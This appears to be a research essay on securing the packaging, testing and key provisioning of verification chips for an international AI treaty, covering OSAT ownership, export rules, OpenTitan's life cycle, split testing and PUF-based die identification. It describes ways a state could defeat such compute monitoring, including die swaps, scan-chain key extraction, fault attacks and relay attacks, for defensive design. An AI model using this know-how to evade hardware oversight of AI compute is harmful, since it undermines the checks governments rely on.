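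The sale came with a licence to AMD's packaging technology. Wilcox cites a 2016 filing in which Tongfu told China's securities regulator that the licence was free, permanent and irrevocable. The two plants may use the technology for any customer, but Tongfu may not use it anywhere else. The licence would continue even if AMD sold its remaining stake. Wilcox worries that Tongfu could use the technology in work for Chinese AI chip designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon, but found no later public filing that documents this.

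AMD still depends heavily on these plants. According to Tongfu's annual report, Tongfu is AMD's main packaging and test supplier and handles more than 80 per cent of the relevant products. The Suzhou plant mainly serves customers in China, and the Penang plant mainly serves customers abroad. In 2025 the Penang plant validated a package for several 3-nanometre dies and, in October, began testing wafers. It can now both probe wafers and assemble chips, the combination that makes tampering easiest to hide.

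If this plant packaged the 10,000 chips, each side would have reason to worry. Malaysia could admit or refuse inspectors, and its courts would have jurisdiction over the building. Tongfu controls the management, and the Chinese government could pressure Tongfu. AMD knows the technology it licensed and, as such a large customer, can presumably demand audits.

Ownership is probably the most important of these for preventing tampering, because the owner's staff handle the dies and keep the logs. Tongfu names "equity control" in its annual report as the safeguard for its assets in Penang. An American inspector would therefore have good reason to treat the plant as Chinese, even though it is in Malaysia and uses American technology. The location would still be useful, because Malaysia, as a third country, could admit both sides' inspectors on equal terms.

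### The American list of approved packagers

The United States has already tried to use packaging plants as a checkpoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, worried that a customer could order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then pay another firm to build it into a package that broke the performance limits. The fab would never see the finished product. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that took effect in January 2025, addresses this by presuming, unless shown otherwise, that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if a fab or an OSAT wants to export it and it was made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors.

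There are three ways to overcome the presumption. An approved OSAT can package the chip and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The fab can also package the chip itself, outside China and other listed countries, and make the same attestation. Finally, the chip can come from a designer that the government has approved or that meets certain conditions. The OSAT therefore vouches for particular products, while the quarterly reports that the rule also requires come from the fabs and cover some of the designers they work for.

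The original list names 24 firms, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Intel, Samsung and smaller companies such as Malaysia's KESM. Firms with a parent in China or Macau cannot join, because the Bureau thinks they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". Wilcox notes that this excludes Tongfu's Penang plant, but overstates the rule in writing that every shipment of advanced chips through an unapproved packager needs a licence. The presumption does not apply to chips from approved designers such as AMD, whoever packages them.

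The scheme was apparently still in force in the summer of 2026. The official list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, was in the regulations in June 2025, a month after the government announced that it would rescind a related rule on AI chip exports. CustomsMobile, a private site that republishes the regulations, still carried the list's heading on 16 July 2026 and the application requirements for new firms, in its copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, on 6 August.

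The Bureau turned to packagers because a packager knows which dies went into the finished part and a fab often doesn't, and that reason also applies to a treaty. But the attestation would do little to protect a verification chip. The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors per square millimetre that its manufacturing process allows, then adding up the results. An impostor die of the same size, made on the same process, would give the same count. The count also can't be used to tell who has a copy of the keys. Many verification chips would fall outside the rule anyway, because a small security chip can use an older process, and even one made on a newer process would have far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

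The rule also depends on one government deciding whom to trust. If China applied the same test for pressure, it could reject Amkor and Intel because their parent companies are American. It could also argue that ASE and TSMC are under pressure, since the Bureau can remove them from its list. A treaty would need a list that both governments accept, and that list might be very short.

### What the new plants change

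Six large outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) plan to spend about $19 billion in 2026, with ASE accounting for more than half, according to Toyo Keizai's *台湾の半導体後工程に巨額設備投資額* (2026). All six are headquartered in Taiwan, China or the United States, so most of this spending will not put plants under a neutral owner.

The main US site is Arizona, where Amkor has broken ground on a new campus (TechInsights, *Company Earnings*, 2026). TSMC recently signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the state (Wang, *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*, June 2026). TSMC already makes wafers there, so AI accelerators could eventually be both fabricated and packaged in the United States. That would matter if the verification functions were inside the accelerator, and it would probably reassure American inspectors and worry Chinese ones. It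 makes little difference to a chip with 64 wires, which existing plants can package.

Other projects add sites in third countries. DIGITIMES's *Global Expansion of 2.5D/3D Packaging* (2026) describes advanced packaging spreading to Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and the United States, with Malaysia becoming a key location outside Taiwan. Taiwan's Chipbond has opened a plant in Penang that cost close to $200 million, according to SEMI (2026). Samsung plans to spend $4 billion on a packaging and test plant in Vietnam, where Amkor is also expanding, according to TrendForce's *Semiconductor Packaging and Testing Capacity Race Intensifies* (2026). For a simple verification chip, these projects increase the choice of countries much more than the choice of owners.

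India has also approved several packaging plants since 2023, including one in Gujarat for the American memory maker Micron and one in Assam for India's Tata. The Tata plant is more relevant to a treaty because neither its owner nor its site is American, Chinese or Taiwanese. Beijing might still object, since China and India have a long-running border dispute. The parties would not have to wait for a new plant, because Carsem, a Malaysian-owned company, has packaged ordinary lead-frame chips in Ipoh, Malaysia, for decades.

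## Have treaty proposals dealt with packaging and test?

AI treaties could need trusted chip packaging fairly soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme it describes, states would have to build narrow-purpose verification hardware and install it in those data centres, and someone would have to package its chips.

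Most treaty proposals mention packaging and testing, but usually as a way to count AI chips as they leave the factory. Much less has been written about whether a verification chip leaves the plant with the right die inside and keys that nobody has copied.

### A footnote in 2024

The clearest gap is in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It describes an early version of the guarantee processor, which sits with the AI chip inside a sealed chassis. The memo's first requirement is that nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, even by "highly sophisticated physical tampering". A footnote excludes "solutions to secure the assembly chain" from the proposal, such as finding and inspecting fabs and tracing components in transit between factories.

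The footnote therefore excludes secret fabs as well as packaging. A short memo that calls for prototypes within about 16 months has to leave something out, but this omission weakens its main promise, because a tamper sensor protects whatever is sealed inside. If a packaging plant had already put an impostor die into the secure processor, the sensor would protect the impostor. The memo also expresses the hope that such devices would make central chip registries, and even human inspections, unnecessary. That is hard to believe while the assembly chain is unprotected, because somebody would still have to inspect the plants.

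The memo does suggest powering the devices during shipment, much as refrigerated freight is kept cold, so that the tamper sensors keep working. This protects the finished chassis, but not the reel of processors shipped earlier from the packaging plant to the chassis factory.

Hardware security experts were already involved in this work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held in August 2024, the same month as the memo. Its executive summary lists the open challenges as tamper resistance, privacy, flexibility across different chips and networks, cost, and lead time. Packaging and testing are not on the list, although co-author Kanad Basu had helped write the 2020 study of interposer security. The workshop participants were probably more interested in what the devices could do than in who would make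 them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which followed in 2025, does consider backdoors inserted during manufacture.

### What "tamper-evident" covers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how feasible many verification tools would be. They rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. This category covers video surveillance, tamper-evident seals or packaging on chips, and possibly remote attestation, in which a chip proves its condition over a network. They add that these tools help detect violators but don't prevent tampering, so they need enforcement as well.

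The packaging problem is further from solved than this rating could suggest. A tamper-evident package shows whether somebody has interfered with a chip since the package was closed, but not what was put inside it. The rating also covers several tools, and cameras in a data centre are much closer to ready than a package that would reveal tampering by a state.

In a separate discussion of production, Scher and Thiergart worry that a state might insert a backdoor while chips are being made. They suggest that a treaty register the key plants, track chips, inspect and continuously monitor fabs, and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The parties might also have to evaluate each other's designs and test the resulting chips. Scher and Thiergart focus mostly on fabs because fewer than 20 of them make cutting-edge AI chips. They mention the later steps only in a parenthetical remark that chips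 "undergo further development" before they reach a data centre.

For AI accelerators this is a fairly small omission, since few plants can do the advanced packaging. It matters more for a separate verification chip, which many ordinary plants could package. Scher and Thiergart propose a chain of custody for AI chips, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components. But they also assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, and such a state could get a firm to falsify its records. The records would be much more reliable if both sides kept them.

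### Oversight of assembly in the six-layer paper

Baker and colleagues are more explicit, listing untrusted supply chains as one of the main obstacles to relying on security features inside AI chips, "especially for hypothetical U.S.-China verification". For separate monitoring devices, they suggest that the host scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and oversee their manufacturing and assembly. The inspector could use suppliers it trusts, vet the devices in similar ways, and put them in tamper-evident enclosures. They warn that this would be challenging. They mention overseeing assembly only in part of one bullet point, and don't say who would stand where or what they would watch.

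An appendix lists assembly companies among the parties that might be dishonest. It also notes that hardware security researchers often already assume a dishonest manufacturer or assembly and test firm. Baker and colleagues address the harder case, in which the chip's designer is dishonest too.

Their main check on the hardware is delayering, in which technicians strip a chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the agreed design. They propose delayering a random sample of chips, and speeding up the process by working on different layers of several identical chips at once. Delayering would also catch a substitute die in any sampled chip, whether the fab or the packaging plant was responsible, but it would not show that somebody had copied a key. Technicians who dissolved the package without first examining it could also destroy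 evidence of an added component.

Baker and colleagues recognise that generating keys securely is difficult when the designer and manufacturer are untrusted. If a key is stolen, they propose revoking it, which means telling everyone to stop accepting signatures made with it. This works only after someone has noticed the theft.

Their selected research problems include matching a scanned layout to its design, building network taps and making server enclosures tamper-proof, but none is specific to the packaging plant or the provisioning station. They write that most of the problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025. Security research usually assumes that somebody, such as the chip's maker or its user, can be trusted, but under a treaty the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all be working for the same government.

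### Draft treaties that count chips

One draft treaty names packaging and testing. It appears, with notes on each article, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligent AI. The notes on chip production suggest monitoring the makers of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, then "subsequent steps (e.g., packaging, testing, server assembly)". *Article II*, which defines the treaty's terms, counts machines that test, assemble or package AI chips as manufacturing equipment and leaves the full list of equipment to an annex.

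Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of manufacturing equipment would not, because a state could build up a supply chain and then leave the treaty. Members could therefore find it harder to buy packaging machines than AI chips.

These measures are meant to stop anyone from building up a secret stock of AI chips. An inspector who only counted finished accelerators would miss a swapped die, since the total would be the same. The draft would also be of little help with a separate verification chip. According to the notes, inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic circuits, but a small security chip has neither. A machine that bonds 64 wires to such a chip would fall outside the definition unless the annex included it or the plant also used it for AI chips.

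Koopmanschap and Barten similarly propose tracking every new AI chip covered by an agreement from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. They think this is feasible largely because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that accelerators need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do. The comparison works for counting chips, but chips, unlike plutonium, can hold secret keys, and a treaty must also address chips that are accounted for but compromised.

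### How the Pentagon buys trusted chips

American defence buyers took packaging seriously long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. In the mid-2000s the Pentagon arranged for IBM to make sensitive chips in a government-vetted plant, and this grew into the Trusted Foundry Program. Baker and colleagues mention the programme in a footnote as a possible way for an inspector to find a designer and a fab it can trust.

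Despite its name, the programme covers more than foundries (another word for fabs). The Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon agency that runs the accreditation, also accredits firms for packaging, assembly, testing, design, making the masks that fabs print from, and brokering chips. A firm is accredited for particular services, and a chip counts as trusted only if accredited firms handle it at every step. A packaging firm has to maintain an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering, and protect the parts from reverse engineering. Firms that handle classified work also need a security clearance for the site, which restricts foreign ownership and who can enter.

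The Pentagon's Instruction 5200.44, first issued in 2012, requires military programmes to use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use in the systems it covers. The requirement does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which the military also buys in large numbers. For those, the Pentagon's Joint Federated Assurance Center began publishing guidance in 2022 that sets three levels of assurance according to how much harm a compromised part could do.

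The most detailed advice concerns field-programmable gate arrays, chips that the buyer configures after manufacture. The threats it lists include malicious counterfeits and an adversary who interferes with system assembly, keying or provisioning. The recommended precautions include buying from authorised distributors and checking the chip's cryptographic identity. "System assembly" here means building the chip into equipment, so this part of the guidance is more useful for provisioning than for packaging.

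### Why rivals cannot share the scheme

Many of an accredited plant's practices would suit a treaty, such as locked stores, records of who handled each lot, and supervised destruction of rejects. But the customer has to rely on the US government's assurance that the staff are trustworthy.

If an accredited American plant packaged the 10,000 verification chips for use in China, the United States, as inspector, could be fairly confident that nobody had slipped in a chip that signed false reports. The Chinese host would know only that the government it suspected of spying had chosen the staff. The staff's security clearances would make matters worse, because they would have promised to keep American secrets, which could include a Trojan in the chip. A Chinese accreditation scheme would create the same problem in reverse.

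If both governments vetted the same plant, each would want to exclude people whom the other could give orders to. Each would also be reluctant to show its rival how it vets staff or what it had found out about them. Even if both approved the plant, either could later pressure someone who worked there.

Around 2020 some Pentagon officials began to argue for "zero trust", an approach that relies more on evidence about the chip itself and less on vetting the factory. They wanted this partly because the most advanced commercial fabs were outside the trusted scheme. Zero trust is a better model for a treaty than accreditation, because two rivals can examine the same evidence, such as an X-ray of the chip.

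### How far "overlooked" is fair

Defence procurement has accredited packaging and test firms since the 2000s, and hardware security researchers have also examined the risks. Studies of interposers and package-level Trojans appeared in 2020 and 2022, and *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) notes that researchers had already raised possible threats in advanced packaging because most outsourced plants are outside the United States.

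The word fits the AI treaty literature much better, though less well since 2025. The 2024 memo explicitly set the problem aside. Baker and colleagues then named assembly firms as possible adversaries but said little about how to watch them.

The most relevant work from 2026 is *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford paper published in April (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). It sets out the possible attacks from design through manufacturing and finds that no single countermeasure is enough. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage, which would surely include verification chips. It also suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways for firms to share manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets, which is closer to what two rivals need than accreditation by either one.

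*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks in the Oxford paper include "package-level die substitution", and cites that paper in support of a design that needs no jointly trusted processor. But it places the countermeasures that Ilhan and colleagues survey at the design and fabrication stages, both of which come before a die swap.

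## What access do a chip's test circuits give, and can it be closed?

Only wafer probe and the final test check each of the 10,000 chips individually, so an inspector would want to take part in both. Both tests use circuits that designers build into each chip for testing. Closing those circuits keeps people from misusing them, but it also stops an honest inspector from using them.

### How the circuits work

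A small security chip might have 100,000 storage cells, each holding one bit, with logic gates between them. An engineer using only the chip's pins might need a very long series of inputs to make a fault in one particular gate show, and the wrong result might never reach a pin. Designers therefore add a second path, called a scan chain, that links the cells in a row. In test mode the chain works as a shift register, so each clock tick moves every bit along by one cell, while a new bit enters at one end and an old bit leaves at the other. The tester shifts in a pattern and lets the chip run normally for one tick, so that the gates write their results into the cells. It then shifts the results out and compares them with those predicted by a simulation of the design.

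Short chains make this fast. Suppose the designer splits the 100,000 cells into 100 chains of 1,000, and the tester applies 1,000 patterns with the clock at 50 MHz. Each pattern takes 1,000 ticks to shift in, while the results of the previous pattern shift out, so the test needs about 1 million ticks, or 0.02 seconds. The whole batch would take 200 seconds, plus the time to move the chips. With a single chain of 100,000 cells, the test would take 2 seconds per chip and about five and a half hours for the batch.

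A hundred scan chains, each with its own input and output, would need 200 connections, but the example package has 64. A real design would therefore feed many chains from a few pins and compress the results on the chip.

JTAG, a standard port named after the Joint Test Action Group that proposed it, needs only four or five pins. Engineers originally designed it to check solder joints on circuit boards. Chip makers now also use it to reach scan chains and, when debugging, to stop a processor and read its memory.

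Built-in self-test needs even less contact with the outside. A circuit on the chip generates the test patterns, runs them, and compresses the results into one short number called a signature. The tester sees only the signature and compares it with the expected value. If faults are random, a faulty chip will match a 32-bit signature by accident about once in 4 billion times. But a deliberately altered circuit could store the expected signature and output it.

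Scan gives an inspector better evidence than a signature, because an impostor die would have to produce the right values in 100,000 cells for patterns that the inspector may have chosen just beforehand. It could hardly do that without containing most of the genuine circuit, so a passed scan test is strong evidence that the expected circuit is there. It is only weak evidence that nothing has been added, because the die could also contain a hardware Trojan, which ordinary test cases rarely trigger (Behnam, 2018, *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*).

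### Why the same access is dangerous

Cryptographers usually design a cipher to withstand an attacker who sees only its inputs and outputs. But partway through an encryption, the chip's storage cells hold values that depend closely on the key, and a scan chain can read those values out. Writing to the cells can be as harmful as reading them, for example if one cell records whether a security check has passed.

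Yang, Wu and Karri (2004), in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Data Encryption Standard*, showed that this was a practical problem by recovering the secret key from a hardware version of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and governments had used for decades. Other researchers later carried out similar attacks on its successor, AES, and on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the kinds a verification chip would use to sign its reports. Some of these attacks worked on chips that compress their test results, so compression is no substitute for closing the port.

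Engineers disagreed from the start about whether the conflict between test access and security could be resolved. Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers*, a press report on the 2004 finding, quotes the view that full test access is "in complete contradiction to security requirements". One panellist was optimistic that proper control of the chip's life cycle would stop anyone using the test features while secrets were in use, but Karri was far more pessimistic.

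Recent research often assumes that scan access can be closed after testing. *ARIANNA* (2025) concerns a way of hiding part of a design from the fab by putting it in a small block that the owner configures later. The known attacks on such blocks all rely on some scan access, and the paper assumes that designers will prevent them by blowing fuses after testing or protecting the scan chain in another way. It did not test whether this protection would hold against a state with the chip in its own laboratory, which a treaty has to consider.

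### A factory test function in a military-grade chip

A public argument in 2012 showed how hard it can be to tell a backdoor from a test function. The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array, a chip that the buyer configures, from Actel, an American company that Microsemi had bought. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a function in the silicon that let anyone with the right key override the owner's protections, reprogram the chip and read its protected contents. They said that the function was among additional functions of the JTAG port and that they had extracted the key.

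An early draft became public by accident on 28 May, and headlines accused Chinese manufacturers of planting the function. Microsemi replied that it disables the internal test facility on every chip it ships, and that nobody can enter the test mode on a configured chip without the customer's passcode. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* also quotes the company as saying that "there is no designed feature" for getting around the user's security. Microsemi could not confirm or deny the finding because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment.

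*Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reprints the researchers' answer. They said that the key was the same in every chip of four product families, and that the company did not tell customers that they had to program a special fuse to protect the function properly. They also said that even the strongest setting was open to fault attacks, in which someone disturbs a chip at the right moment so that it skips a check.

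Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security found no evidence that China was responsible or that the function was malicious. He thought it was probably a debugging feature, perhaps part of a JTAG block that Actel had bought from another firm. He also thought a manufacturer could hardly have added anything so complex, though it could easily have flipped a bit that turned a disabled feature back on.

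Graham seems to have been mostly right. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi has since confirmed that the function is the factory test interface. He also denies ever having blamed China, but the same web page carries an older letter to officials about "a previously unknown backdoor inserted by the manufacturer" of a chip made in China, which helps explain the headlines. His co-author's company also owned the scanning technique and wanted customers for it.

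Whatever the motive, the chip was less secure than its buyers thought. In a treaty, the same discovery could end cooperation, because neither side would readily accept that an undeclared way into the chip was left over from testing. The parties would need a complete list of test functions before the wafers were made. They would also need to ban any key that opens every chip, because a leak of that key would compromise the whole batch.

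### OpenTitan's life cycle

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that Google and several partners started, is a good example of how to close test access in stages. Each chip records its current state in one-time programmable memory, which works like a set of fuses, so the chip can move to a later state but never back. Most moves require someone to supply a secret number, called a token. The table summarises the states in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*.

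| State | Scan tests | Processor debugging | Root secrets | How a chip gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Off | Off | None | As it leaves the fab |
| Test, unlocked | On | On | Hardware refuses them | With a token |
| Test, locked | Off | Off | Hardware refuses them | From the unlocked test state |
| Development | Off | On | Allowed | With the test-exit token |
| Production | Off | Off | Allowed | With the test-exit token |
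| Production, final | Off | Off | Allowed | With the test-exit token |
| Return for repair | On | On | Old keys unrecoverable | From production, with a token unique to the chip |
| Scrap | Off | Off | Unusable | From any working state, without a token |

If the 10,000 verification chips followed this design, their dies would be almost inert when the wafers arrived. At wafer probe, the tester would supply a token that is the same for all raw chips, run the scan and analogue tests, burn in a serial number and write the tokens for the later stages. It could then lock the dies again before they were shipped to the assembly plant. After packaging, another tester would unlock each chip, repeat the tests and log the results with the serial number. The exit token would then move the chip into its production state, where scan and debugging are off. Only then could the chip receive or generate the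 root secrets from which it derives its keys.

A chip in the ordinary production state can be reopened so its maker can repair it. Reopening it requires the chip's own token, and the hardware first erases the owner's content from the flash memory. The chip also uses its current state to calculate its keys, so a reopened chip can no longer produce the keys it had in production. A chip in the final production state can never be reopened.

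OpenTitan's designers rejected a temporary debug mode for production chips. The mode would have needed limits on time and restarts, and protection against replay of old permissions. The designers also feared that an outsider could take over a chip in that mode without its processor detecting it. A host would probably like this decision, since a temporary mode could let the inspector in without leaving much of a trace.

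The protection is still incomplete for two rival states, partly because they must trust whoever holds the secrets at the factory. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that neither the fab nor the assembly and test firm can be trusted with secrets, and relies instead on a special server on the factory floor, with a secure module for its keys. Even if the chip generates its own secrets, the server signs the certificate showing that the chip is genuine, so whoever controls the server could certify a fake.

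The design also assumes that the fab and the test firm do not collude to defeat the check that proves to the server that a chip is genuine. OpenTitan says it has considered some mitigations. The assumption is reasonable for a commercial chip, but a single government might have power over both companies.

The tester at wafer probe also receives the unlock tokens in readable form. Somebody who copied them could reopen locked dies in transit, though the dies would not yet hold any keys to steal. OpenTitan counts every attempt to change state, including attempts with a wrong token, which could help detect this. The route described above takes four state changes, from raw to unlocked, locked, unlocked again and production. If inspectors could read the count, a total above four would be a reason to set the chip aside.

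Once the chip is installed, the host has years to attack it. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026), a review of ways to test a design before manufacture, notes that a deliberate fault during a security-critical transition, such as a voltage glitch or a laser pulse, may let an attacker bypass a check. To counter this, OpenTitan treats any unrecognised pattern in the state memory as invalid and turns off everything in the chip. This protects the keys from accidental or clumsy changes, but how well it resists a skilled attacker varies by chip and would have to be measured.

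The host may worry more about the scrap state. Moving a chip there doesn't require its owner's consent, and according to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the circuit that controls the states accepts requests from software as well as from outside the chip. A malicious software update might therefore be able to permanently disable every chip that installed it. This would work as a remote off switch, so the parties would have to declare it or prevent software from using it.

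### Tests that the plant cannot read

A chip's life-cycle state determines when its test circuits are open, but while they are open, the plant still reports its own test results. Split testing has another party decide which chips pass, so the plant cannot present rejects as good chips.

*CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheme in which the plant runs the tests but cannot interpret the results. At wafer probe, each chip generates a random number and uses it to lock its functions and scramble the output of its scan chains. The chip encrypts the number so that only the design owner can read it. The plant sends the owner the serial numbers, the encrypted numbers and the scrambled results. The owner then works out what each chip's output should have been and reports which dies passed.

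After packaging, the owner sends a fresh random number that changes the scrambling, so the plant cannot copy its earlier answers and skip the test. The owner then issues an unlocking key for each chip that passes. Chips without a key do not work properly, and the owner can count the keys it has issued. This would deal with both rejects and surplus dies. It should also expose some die swaps, though the scheme was not designed for that, because a substituted die would not have the random number from wafer probe.

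Rahman and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, on 40 simulated chips for each of two standard benchmark circuits. In the better settings, about half of the scrambled bits differed from the true ones, the same error rate as random guessing. For a design with 10 million gates, the extra circuits took up about 0.02 to 1.6 per cent of the area. They would take up a larger share of a small security chip, but probably still an acceptable one.

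Locks of this type have a mixed record. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) cites an attack that broke every scheme the attack's inventors tried in one family of locks. CSST uses a simpler lock from outside that family, so the result does not show that CSST is broken, but it is a good reason for a treaty not to depend on a lock that nobody has seriously attacked. Guin's *Robust Design-for-Security (DFS) Architecture for Enabling Trust in Integrated Circuits* presents a cell that turns off scan access once the chip has run normally, but still allows factory tests at an untrusted site before activation. The same work demonstrates a Trojan attack that can break any locked circuit. Most of the Trojan risk is removed for the example batch because both sides are assumed to accept the wafers.

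Another method, LL-ATPG, avoids sending the real key to the plant. According to an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research network, it tests a locked chip with dummy "valet" keys, which let the tester check most of the circuit without learning the key that activates the chip.

All these schemes assume a single design owner whom everyone else in the chain is supposed to obey. If the inspector had that role in a treaty, it alone would know which chips had really passed, and it could refuse to unlock chips for the host's data centres. If the host had that role, the inspector would have to accept the host's word for the results. A treaty version would need two owners. Each chip would encrypt its random number so that the owners had to cooperate to read it, or so that each could read it alone. The second option is simpler and lets both sides check every result, but either side could then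 leak the numbers to the plant.

### What to leave open

The inspector loses the most when the test port is closed. Once a chip is in production, the inspector can have it sign a message, but this shows only that the chip holds the right key. A package with an added component, like the forged French bank cards, would still pass that check. The host also loses the ability to look inside a chip it suspects of copying its data.

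One option is to leave the test port open on a chip that stores no secrets. Either side could then test the chip at any time without risk of leaking a key. But the chip could not sign its reports to prove where they came from, so someone would have to carry the readings out by hand or pass them to a second chip that holds a key. An open port would also expose the data flowing through the chip, which may be the host's most valuable secrets, and the host could use the port to write false values into the chip while it was running. Open ports therefore suit spare chips and test samples much better than chips in service.

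A better plan for the whole batch is to finish every test before creating any secrets. Both parties could take part in a last full scan test with all test access open, no matter who else attends, and then watch the chip move into its final state before it generates its own keys. OpenTitan's hardware already enforces this order. This plan comes close to Bellemare's goal of a root key that no party knows before, during or after its creation.

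The order is less safe with a PUF, which derives a key from manufacturing variation, because that variation exists as soon as the fab makes the die. A tester with scan access might read the PUF's output during the joint test and learn the key before the chip officially creates it. Designers could keep the PUF out of reach of the test circuits. They could also mix in fresh electrical noise after the port closes, much as Flashbots suggests combining the two sources. Inspectors cannot prove that every port is closed. They can check that the declared port no longer responds, but in the ProASIC3, specialists needed new equipment to find a function that was not on any customer's list.

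The parties could also keep a way to reopen chips that needs both of them. In OpenTitan, the chip's maker controls the repair token. A treaty chip could instead require two tokens, one from each party. If the chip stored only a one-way hash of each token, a number that is easy to calculate from the token but practically impossible to reverse, the tester that wrote the hashes could not work out the tokens. Either party could refuse to provide its token, but a host that kept refusing would draw suspicion.

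This would restore some of the access inspectors lose when the port is closed. They could pick a few installed chips at random, open them with both tokens, repeat the scan tests and compare the results with those from wafer probe. The opened chips could never return to service, so each audit would use up a few spares, which is cheap for a chip of this size. If the chip followed OpenTitan exactly, the audit would also destroy evidence, because moving the chip to its repair state erases the owner's software. Inspectors would have to record that software first, which would mean relying on a chip they had not yet opened.

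## How can a die be tied to its package so that a swap shows?

To show that a packaged die came from one of the accepted wafers, the parties need a feature that differs between two dies of identical design and that nobody can choose. A physical unclonable function (PUF) provides one. A joint scan test would not be enough, because a second fab with the same design could make a die that also passes. A serial number in fuses would not be enough either, because somebody could burn the same number into another die.

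### Enrolment and re-reading

The simplest PUF is a block of ordinary memory. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending mostly on tiny accidental differences between its transistors. Each die produces nearly the same pattern every time, and its pattern is unrelated to those of other dies.

At wafer probe, while the dies are still on the accepted wafers, the tester reads 256 of these bits from each die and stores them with the die's wafer coordinate and test result. The host and the inspector both watch this step, called enrolment, and each keeps a copy of the file, which is only about 340 kilobytes for 10,530 dies. After packaging, the tester reads the same 256 bits again and counts how many differ from the record.

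Some bits in a die's 256-bit record will always change when the die is read again. Suppose that 5 per cent do, though engineers would have to measure the figure for the real design. A genuine die then differs from its own record in 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.5. A different die has an even chance of matching each bit, so it differs in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.

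If the parties accept a chip when 40 bits or fewer differ, the threshold is nearly 8 standard deviations above the average for a genuine die and 11 below the average for a different die. A genuine die would fail about once in 18 billion tries, and a different die would pass about once in 10³⁰. Somebody who made a million impostor dies and used the closest match would still have almost no chance of passing.

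These odds assume that the bits are independent. If they came in groups of four that always agreed, the response would hold only 64 independent bits, and a different die would pass about once in 100 million tries, which is still good enough. A higher error rate would cause more trouble, and it could arise because the epoxy puts stress on the die or because the two readings happen at different temperatures. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 18 of the 10,000 genuine chips would fail, and each would look like an attempted swap. A threshold of 64 would make both kinds of mistake negligible again. The parties should therefore measure the error rate on packaged samples and agree on the threshold before the batch starts, because neither side would accept a change made after some chips had failed.

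The file also helps account for rejects and surplus dies. A packaged chip that matches a record marked "failed" is a reject that somebody passed off as good. Two chips that match the same record cannot both be genuine. Any record without a packaged chip should correspond to a die that witnesses saw destroyed or locked away.

### What a match proves

In the simple version, both parties hold the file, so either could load the 256 recorded bits into an impostor die with a small writable memory and have it output them on request. A joint scan test makes this harder, because the impostor would also need the genuine circuit, but a scheme in which knowing the record did not help would be better.

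A die can prove its identity after packaging by turning its PUF response into a key pair at wafer probe. It also stores error-correction data, called helper data, which let it recover exactly the same key from a slightly different reading later. The parties record only the public key. After packaging, each party picks a fresh random number and the die signs it. The error-correcting code replaces the threshold for mismatched bits, because it can repair a few wrong bits but not the 128 or so expected from a different die. A real design would need more than 256 cells, since the helper data reveal something about the response. This key should only identify the die. The chip would create the key for its treaty reports later, after its test circuits have closed.

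A valid signature then shows that the enrolled die produced it, but the forged French bank cards demonstrated that the die may not be alone in the package. The enrolled die might even be outside the package, with an impostor inside relaying questions to it and answers back.

The parties can make a distant relay much harder by testing each chip in a shielded box, where the only connections are the tester's own wires. Timing can also help expose a relay if the die's response time is very consistent. A relay to a building 300 metres away adds at least 2 microseconds for the round trip. A relay inside the same package adds almost nothing, so detecting a second die beside the first requires an X-ray or some other way to look inside.

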